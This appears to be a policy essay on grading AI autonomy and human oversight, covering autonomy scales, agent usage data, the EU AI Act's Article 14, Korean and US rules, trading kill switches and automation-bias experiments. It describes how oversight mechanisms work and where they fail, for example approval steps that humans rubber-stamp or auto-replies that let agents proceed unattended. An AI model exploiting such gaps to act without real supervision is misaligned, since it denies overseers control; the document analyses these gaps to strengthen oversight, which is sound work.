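In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses three AI levels, each in two parts, which largely follow the stages that Parasuraman and colleagues described. At level 1 the system helps a pilot or controller take in and analyse information (1A) or choose what to do (1B). At level 2 it acts as the person directs (2A), or decides and acts under the person's supervision (2B). At level 3 it acts on its own, either with a person who steps in when alerted (3A) or with no supervision (3B). EASA's 2024 guidance for developers covers only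 levels 1 and 2, and what EASA expects of a system partly depends on its level. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants EASA to certify its system has good reason to follow it.

The AI Act affects aviation separately from these levels. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU's 2026 amendments extended the Commission's duty to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The duty covers any AI safety component, whether it advises a pilot or flies the aircraft.

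### User roles for AI agents

AI agents are harder to grade than cars, partly because developers disagree about what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently in its definition, while Anthropic emphasises models that direct their own processes and use of tools. An agent's tasks also vary far more than a car's. The same product might summarise a report and then buy a plane ticket.

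Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid listing tasks by asking what role the user has. Imagine that the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that can handle a whole application:

| Level | User's role | How the lender's agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | A loan officer runs the case and asks the agent to look things up |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the officer can take over any part |
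| L3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for the officer's expertise, for example on irregular income |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the officer only when it is stuck or needs consent for a step such as a refusal |
| L5 | Observer | The officer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but nothing else |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice by the developer. The same model, working on the same files with the same tools, could fit any row of the table.

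Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the request, which can be another AI agent. On their scale, an agent that constantly consults a second agent could therefore count as L2 or L3 even if no person is involved. The levels also describe only the user's position. At the lender, the user is the loan officer, and the applicant has no more say at L1 than at L5.

No law gives these levels legal effect, but Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that could. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified agent. The developer would have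 to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, uses a different basis for setting the level. It adapts the SAE and EASA scales into five tiers, from T0 for tools that only read or suggest to T4 for agents that act within strict limits without anyone's approval at the time. One T2 example, similar to the lender's case, is a loan agent that checks an applicant's credit and income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, an agent handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises.

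Switching on an approval step is not enough for the bank's agent to qualify for T2. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval log for signs that reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others. If the log shows that reviewers approve reflexively, they classify the agent as T3 whatever its settings. The bank's clerk has under a minute for each file, so her approvals could easily put the agent in the higher tier without any change to the software.

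### Declared levels and actual use

SAE takes nearly the opposite approach. It says no test can conclusively establish a driving system's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do and expects the driver to do. For example, in 2020 Tesla told California's regulator that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package was a level 2 system. If that classification was correct, the state's permit rules for autonomous vehicles did not apply to the feature, regardless of its name or whether drivers watched the road.

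A reasonable argument for grading systems by design is that a driver needs to know before setting off whether she has to watch the road, and she can't learn that from how attentive she was on past trips. But a regulator can learn from the declared level only what people are supposed to do, so someone still has to check whether they do it.

Outsiders grading an AI agent often have only the developer's public documents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, on the five user roles. They read websites, manuals and published papers and tried some demos, but did not test how the agents behaved. They also asked the companies for corrections and received substantive comments on four of the 30 entries.

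Many of the products spanned several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. On workplace platforms for building agents, the levels differed more sharply between setup and operation. HubSpot's Breeze was at L1 to L3 while a customer was setting up an agent, but the finished agent could run at L5, starting work whenever a record changed. Breeze required approval for actions by default, but agents that started automatically could run in the background without approval. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, was at L4 to L5 because users could not easily intervene once it had started.

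Staufer and colleagues warn that users of a chat product may not anticipate when a request will lead to real actions, because they use the same window for idle questions and transactions. Labelling the product with its highest level of autonomy would overstate what it does in most conversations, but using its usual level would leave out the cases that a regulator most needs to know about.

For critical infrastructure such as power grids, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends different oversight for different tasks. Software can balance electrical loads on its own, because this happens within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react. For predictive maintenance, a supervisor should be able to override the software, and when service is being restored after a failure, a person should approve each major step. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits.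 The same grid might need several of these arrangements at once, so it makes little sense to assign it a single level of automation.

Settings also change after release. A customer can turn off approvals, and a developer can add a tool or replace the underlying model overnight. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each rating an expiry date and list the changes that would void it, such as another kind of high-consequence action, the removal of a critical control or a new model that could behave differently. This seems right in principle, but a product that changes every week would need frequent retesting. Certificates like those of Feng and colleagues would have the same problem, and a regulator would probably have to decide which changes are too small to require a new test.

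### Why capability tests measure something else

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its ability to do long or difficult tasks, which people often use as a measure of autonomy. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

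The best-known test of task length comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares this with how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked without stopping in practice. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

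METR's five hours are the time a person would take to do the task, while Anthropic's minutes are the time the software ran. A fast model might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes. METR also tests models with nobody interrupting and nothing real at stake. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that METR was wrong, or that people were using under a fifth of what the model could do. A higher task-length score shows that a user could hand over more work, but it doesn't show whether users have done so.

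*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures capability and autonomy on the same tasks. Its metric, TCR@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes when it can call on a person at most *k* times. With unlimited calls, the metric measures capability alone, and with *k* set to zero, it measures what the agent can finish unaided. For example, an agent that completes 80% of its tasks with unlimited help and 30% with none is more capable but less autonomous than one that completes 60% with unlimited help and 55% with none.

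The agents in that work need approval only for actions that would break a rule about where information may flow, and they can plan their steps to avoid such actions. An agent that plans well therefore asks for approval less often while remaining bound by all the same rules. This shows that an agent can act alone more often without people giving up any control.

Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" to assign agents to their levels. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while offering simple approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

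The procedure partly reintroduces the confusion between autonomy and capability that Feng and colleagues want to avoid. An agent might fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval or because it is bad at the tasks. A reckless agent that never asks for help and usually fails would not earn L5, even though a regulator worried about harm would especially want to know about it. Recording how often an agent acts without asking, separately from how often it succeeds, would avoid the problem.

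### Scoring an agent's code

One way to check a developer's description is to read the software's code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* for applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. Because they did not have to run the agents, the method was cheaper and avoided the risk of an agent doing damage during the test.

Each application received a score of lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the order of the agents' interactions in advance, when the agent consults a person, and how much of its work a person can see. On actions, an agent that can only converse scores lower, one with a few preset tools scores in the middle, and one that can run any code scores higher.

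Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight were in the higher band for actions, seven for environment and seven for consulting people, which means that at least some of those seven applications' agents never consulted anyone. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.67 for the order of interactions, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since a regulator would presumably start with what an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or combine several toolkits, which makes the possible actions hard to trace.

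Even a clear setting can mislead. AutoGen lets a developer set an agent to "always" ask for human input after each step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. The setting that looks like level 5 on the 1978 scale then works more like level 6. An evaluator also cannot tell from the code whether an agent that asks before every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several searches, because that depends on what the clicks and searches do. The code also doesn't show whether the person who answers is paying attention.

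Code inspection is probably most useful for ruling things out. For example, a regulator can worry less about payments if the code gives an agent no way to move money. But when the code contains an approval step, someone still has to look at how people use that step.

### What usage data show

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, is the largest attempt so far to observe directly how much a system does alone. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

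Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout. Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as capability. But duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn and so would appear less autonomous.

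Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

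This is plausible, though the data don't show that the new way of supervising is as safe as the old one. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and many interruptions are unrelated to catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help or had changed the requirements.

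Anthropic looked at almost a million individual actions across its business customers. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked the results, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic also could not see what happened outside its service, such as a review by the customer's staff before anything took effect.

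Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since such a rule would make its product slower to use. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, where users can test the result before relying on it, which the lender's clerk can't do with a refusal.

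Newer data measure the division of work more directly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This resembles the stage-by-stage approach of Parasuraman and colleagues, and the two percentages together are more informative than either alone.

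In the same study, each instruction led Claude Code to take about ten actions on average. It took about eight when users kept most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The number also rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. The agent's autonomy therefore depended partly on who was using it, which a certificate issued before release could not reflect. The study excluded sessions that ran without a user's participation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so the results probably understate how much Claude Code does alone.

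Other researchers have proposed simpler ratios. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI in chemistry, suggests dividing the number of points where a person must approve something by the number of consequential decisions. If the lender makes four such decisions on each file (whether it is complete, what score it gets, whether to lend and at what rate) and the clerk approves only one, the ratio is 0.25. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) compares the number of steps people take with the number the agent takes, and records how often people hand control back after stepping in. If an agent takes 40 steps and its user takes ten, the ratio is also 0.25. The second ratio counts work a person did, but the first counts only the approvals a process requires, so the lender's would stay at 0.25 even if the clerk never opened a file.

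### Should regulators use levels at all?

Some of the doubts come from the scales' inventors. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that others had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy because it thought they made designers concentrate on the machine instead of on how the machine and its operator would work together.

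A numbered scale also encourages people to assume that higher levels are more advanced, more dangerous or both. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 agent, which can put itself into a safe state, may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on a bored supervisor to take over. They also note that, judged by actions alone, an agent that works independently but can only read files is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. In both cases, a rule that became stricter at each level could place the stricter requirements on the safer system.

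For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) puts every L5 agent in its highest risk tier, which would include Feng and colleagues' background calculator. This caution is understandable in a screening tool, but a law that did the same would impose heavy duties on harmless software and give developers a reason to add an unnecessary approval button.

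Engineers also dispute whether the scales help with design. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, questioned whether stages and levels are useful, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of his concerns. Experiments support keeping at least the stages. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, co-written by Wickens, found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act make a similar distinction, under which software that recommends an outcome cannot count as merely preparatory.

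The main argument for levels is that regulators need a common vocabulary. Liu and colleagues cite SAE's scale as proof that levels can serve as a basis for regulation in a safety-critical field. Hsu and colleagues want two banks with the same arrangement to describe it in the same words, because supervisors would otherwise struggle to compare banks or spot outliers. NHTSA's crash reports show the benefit, since without an agreed division between driver assistance and automated driving, each manufacturer could decide for itself which crashes belonged in which category.

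This is a good argument for standard descriptions, but a weaker one for a single number or for stricter duties at each step. The UK's law on self-driving cars can use one threshold because the only question is whether anyone has to watch the road. A financial supervisor comparing lenders has more questions, and would learn more from a form recording who gathers the data, who analyses it, who decides and who acts, with approval logs as evidence, than from a declaration that the system is at level 5. The AI Act mentions levels of autonomy but does not list any, so two lenders could describe the same arrangement differently without either breaking a common standard.

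## What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to have human oversight that matches its risks, level of autonomy and context of use, though the Act doesn't define grades of autonomy. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed this duty but kept its wording, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

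The duty starts with the provider, which must design and build a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider has to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. For example, the firm that sells the lender its scoring model should foresee that a clerk with 10,000 files a month might approve them unread.

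### What the overseer must be able to do

A provider can build oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, choose measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the lender's supplier might hide the model's score until the clerk has opened the payslips and noted her own view, and might also tell the lender to have a second clerk recheck 100 refusals a week. The provider must choose these measures before it sells the system and describe them in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow.

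The system must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the lender's clerk and to a control-room operator whose software balances the load on a power grid within milliseconds. This software is also high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of the electricity supply.

| Ability | Loan clerk | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Knows that the model does badly on irregular incomes, and notices if refusals double in a week | Knows which conditions the software was tested in, and gets an alarm when the grid leaves them |
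| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong | Remembers that a precise-looking score can be wrong | Doesn't take a quiet control panel as proof that all is well |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what risk of default a score of 620 stands for | Can tell a real fall in demand from a faulty sensor |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Approves someone the model would refuse, or reopens a refusal | Takes the software out of use before a storm, but can't override a correction that is already over |
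| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pauses all decisions while applicants wait | Hands control to a simpler backup, because switching off outright could cause a blackout |

The grid operator cannot judge individual corrections, but the law doesn't require this. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that oversight can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. They also cite technical guidance from 2024 on using safety functions without AI to protect AI-controlled equipment. A conventional circuit breaker could then handle dangers that develop within milliseconds, while the operator decides when the software may run.

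Article 14 doesn't require the clerk to judge every file either, but she must be able to reject any recommendation. A lender could release most decisions without her review and still comply, although data protection law would treat those decisions as solely automated.

### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The lender's clerk would need to know enough about credit to see when a score makes no sense. She would also need training on this model and its weaknesses. Her authority would be doubtful if she could refuse a loan on her own but needed a manager's permission to approve one against the model's advice. The Act doesn't define "support", but it presumably includes time, and less than a minute per file seems too little.

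Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff as it likes. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Banks and other financial institutions count as having met the ordinary monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This spares them a second set of procedures, but their existing controls may not cover the errors that matter to a rejected applicant.

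Unlike most private deployers, lenders must assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it to evaluate creditworthiness. They must also describe how they will carry out human oversight and send the results of the assessment to the supervising authority.

Lawyers disagree about how Articles 14 and 26 fit together. Some argue that Article 14 binds only the developer, because it covers how to build a system. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, replies that oversight by one party alone would defeat the purpose of oversight, so the two articles must govern developers and deployers together. One of his examples is Robodebt, a system that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared benefit records with annual tax data, miscalculated what people owed, and left them to prove the debts wrong. The flaw was in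 the design, but officials also relied on the results without checking them.

Constantino concedes that it is not yet clear how the courts will read the two articles. In practice, the supplier's instructions for use may matter more than the courts' reading. If the instructions require ten minutes for each refusal, a lender that allows one minute has broken Article 26, however Article 14 is read. A supplier has some reason to write strict instructions, since they shift blame to its customers. But it also competes for those customers, and most lenders would rather buy software that needs fewer clerks.

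### The two-person check for face matches

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this puts two humans in the loop.

A second review protects people mainly if it is done "separately", as the law requires. Suppose a stadium is allowed to scan for banned fans, and its system wrongly flags 50 people in a season. A reviewer who mistakenly confirms 10% of false matches would let five of them be stopped. With two such reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, the expected number falls to one every two seasons. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the number stays at five a season. With real reviewers,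 it would probably be somewhere between, since a lookalike who fools one person may well fool another.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, whereas an error at the stadium makes someone miss a football match. Police who use such a system on recorded footage still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on its output, but one reviewer could be enough to meet that requirement.

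### The draft European standard

Article 14 doesn't specify details such as how quickly an alarm must sound. EU lawmakers left those to technical standards, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The committee can still change the draft, which came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards institute DIN.

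A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, as Smuha explains. The draft can't have that effect until it is final and the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that put AI systems on the market or into service. A lender that buys its model would therefore encounter the standard mostly through its supplier's instructions.

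The full draft must be bought, but DIN publishes its table of contents for free. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. For example, a manager might read last month's refusals, a clerk might open a file because the software has flagged a contradiction, and a control-room operator might watch the grid throughout a shift. These categories resemble Baum and Laux's distinction between people who can step in before a decision takes effect and people who can only correct later decisions.

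The draft covers reaction time in its own section, under risk management. A person can prevent a harm only if they can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. If the lender releases its decisions at six each evening, the clerk has eight hours to correct a mistaken refusal made at ten in the morning. A grid operator cannot respond in time to a fault that can damage the grid in a tenth of a second, because a person takes about a quarter of a second just to react to a light.

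Another section covers systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently accept that such systems exist. Others cover overload and conflict, and limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves measures to the deployer. Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which a provider might try to satisfy with an on-screen warning. The draft also has a section on testing for this bias, and such tests could show whether the warning changes anything.

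The draft treats disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state as four separate functions. The clerk disregards the score if she decides from the documents instead. She overrides it if she turns the model's refusal into an approval. Reversing means undoing something that has already taken effect, which is often harder. She can withdraw a refusal letter after a week, but by then the applicant may have lost the house he wanted to buy. Moving to a safe state concerns the whole system. For the lender, it might mean holding every decision until someone finds the fault.

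### South Korea and US federal agencies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. The category includes evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, such as loan assessments, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Under the government's draft rules, as summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, operators must define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and roll back its actions, schedule inspections and train staff. They must also publish the name and contact details of a responsible manager, which the EU does not require of deployers.

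It is less clear who has to do all this. The ministry's guidelines treat a company that only uses an AI tool in its own business as a "user" whom the Act protects, so the duties fall on whoever developed or supplied the tool. A Korean lender that bought its model might have no duty under the Act to oversee it, although the clerk works for the lender and only the lender can give her more time. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer in Seoul, complained in November 2026 that the division of duties was unclear (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, "How far does high-impact AI extend?").

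Korea also uses human involvement to decide which systems are high-impact. The more a person really intervenes, the less likely a system is to qualify, and the ministry has indicated that few systems apart from highly automated cars currently qualify. The European Commission avoids this self-defeating arrangement in its draft guidelines. The effect of Korea's approach depends on how strictly officials judge the human's role. Lee Keun-woo, another Seoul lawyer, warns in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'") that a person's name on the approval line will not be enough if staff just copy the model's ranking. He adds that a screen with only an "approve" button would leave a record that the involvement was a formality.

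Korean companies risk only light penalties for mistakes for now. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties already apply, however, and members of parliament are trying to extend them. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to relaxing labels on generated content"), Ahn (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance.

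The US federal government has imposed a similar duty on itself. In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI. These include training and assessing the people who operate the system or use its output, and ensuring "human oversight, intervention and accountability" in proportion to the risks, according to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*. ML Strategies notes that high-impact AI includes systems whose output is the basis for decisions on access to credit. The memorandum would therefore cover an agency that uses AI to score applicants for disaster loans, but not a private lender.

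An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system or obtain a waiver, which it must disclose publicly. Having to stop is in one respect tougher than a fine, because the agency loses the tool. The deadline was 3 April 2026. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress, some had complied, others were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had instead reclassified their systems, which may have been correct in each case but is also the easiest way to comply.

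The Biden administration's memorandum and the later M-25-21 both required agencies to manage these risks before using AI, though the two administrations agreed on little else in AI policy. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

### When nobody can approve in time

Financial market regulators have dealt for years with machines that act faster than people. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with limited or no human intervention. Since January 2018, firms that trade this way have had to follow detailed rules, whether or not their software counts as AI.

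The best known of these rules requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. Other rules reduce the need for it. The firm must set limits in advance on the price, value and volume of orders, and its software must block orders that exceed them. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event.

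Human overseers need more than a stop button, as a failure at the US trading firm Knight Capital shows. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. When staff did intervene, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

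Knight's software averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, so even an alert within five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed those trades. Limits set in advance could have stopped the software sooner, without anyone watching, and a tested procedure might have kept staff from switching off the wrong code. People overseeing fast systems therefore have to make most of their judgements before the system starts.

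The US military takes a similar view of weapons, which the AI Act does not cover. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. The US government explained in a paper for a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level varies between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that a person can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

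A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a common example. The crew may have only seconds to respond, so they decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and it then detects and fires at missiles by itself. The directive adds more concrete requirements to the broad phrase. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for turning the system on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or obtain further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

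Judging what is "appropriate" carries a more serious risk with an autonomous weapon than in lending, because a mistaken strike cannot be reversed, while a lender may reverse a wrongful refusal if the applicant contests it. A commander who switches on the weapon also has to judge in advance what might enter its area an hour later. The limits on time and area matter because they reduce how much the commander has to predict.

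### Whether the duty is too vague

Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, that two people verify a biometric match. Its other requirements depend on words such as "effectively", "appropriate" and "commensurate". Sharma and Pursiainen observe that policy instruments of this kind set only broad boundaries and rarely work out the details. The lender can't look up whether 58 seconds per file is a violation, although breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. This uncertainty may also make the authority hesitate to impose a fine that it would struggle to defend in court. A careless firm could take advantage of this by producing a policy, a training slide and an override button that nobody uses.

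The usual reply is that oversight has to fit its context, and any fixed number would be wrong in some contexts. A rule of ten minutes per decision might suit mortgage refusals, but it would waste time on straightforward approvals and make the grid software unusable.

Flexibility can even improve oversight. Suppose the model recommends refusing 3,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants, and 800 of those are close to the cut-off. The clerk has 160 hours, which is just under a minute for every file, a little over three minutes for every refusal, or 12 minutes for every borderline refusal. In 12 minutes she can read the payslips and telephone the applicant, but she would not have time to do so if a rule required her to sign every file.

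That choice would create other problems for the lender. The clerk would no longer see the approvals, some of which go to people who can't afford the loan, and she would also miss confident but mistaken refusals. But these problems are known, and the lender could address some of them by checking a random sample of the other files.

The right level of oversight depends on context, which is a convincing argument against a single number for all AI but doesn't justify having no numbers. The EU was able to require trading alerts within five seconds because the rule covers one activity with known speeds and known ways of failing. A financial supervisor could also set a number for consumer loans. A standard written for every sector can't sensibly set how many minutes a reviewer should spend on a loan file, but it can require each firm to work out and record its own figure.

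The lender could report that figure in its fundamental rights assessment, since it already has to describe its oversight there and send the results to the authority. If the form also required the number of files each overseer handles, the time she has for each and the circumstances in which she would stop the system, the authority could compare lenders without setting a universal minimum. A lender that reported 58 seconds when its competitors reported ten minutes would have to explain what its clerk can check in that time.

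## How well human overseers catch errors

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on a competent person noticing when a system is wrong and intervening. Researchers usually test whether people do this by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people reject. People catch some errors in almost every experiment, but the share they catch depends heavily on the task, the reviewer's experience and how the machine presents its advice.

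### Biased advice on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that resembles the lender's situation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

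About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also biased choices against Italians.

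Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, however, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals' frequent disagreement did not remove the discrimination, because they mostly disagreed for reasons other than discrimination. A lender's decisions could likewise remain discriminatory even if its clerk rejects a third of the model's recommendations.

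The incentives may explain part of this, because the professionals were paid for performance, not fairness, and the generic model predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' own checks. Many employers also pay their staff for performance, so the result is still relevant. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that publicised the findings, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

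HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and participants saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. When the suggestions were severely biased, participants chose the group the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. The equal credentials probably contributed to this, since they gave participants no obvious reason to disagree with the AI.

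### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Medicine has the best evidence because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors given error-free advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output.

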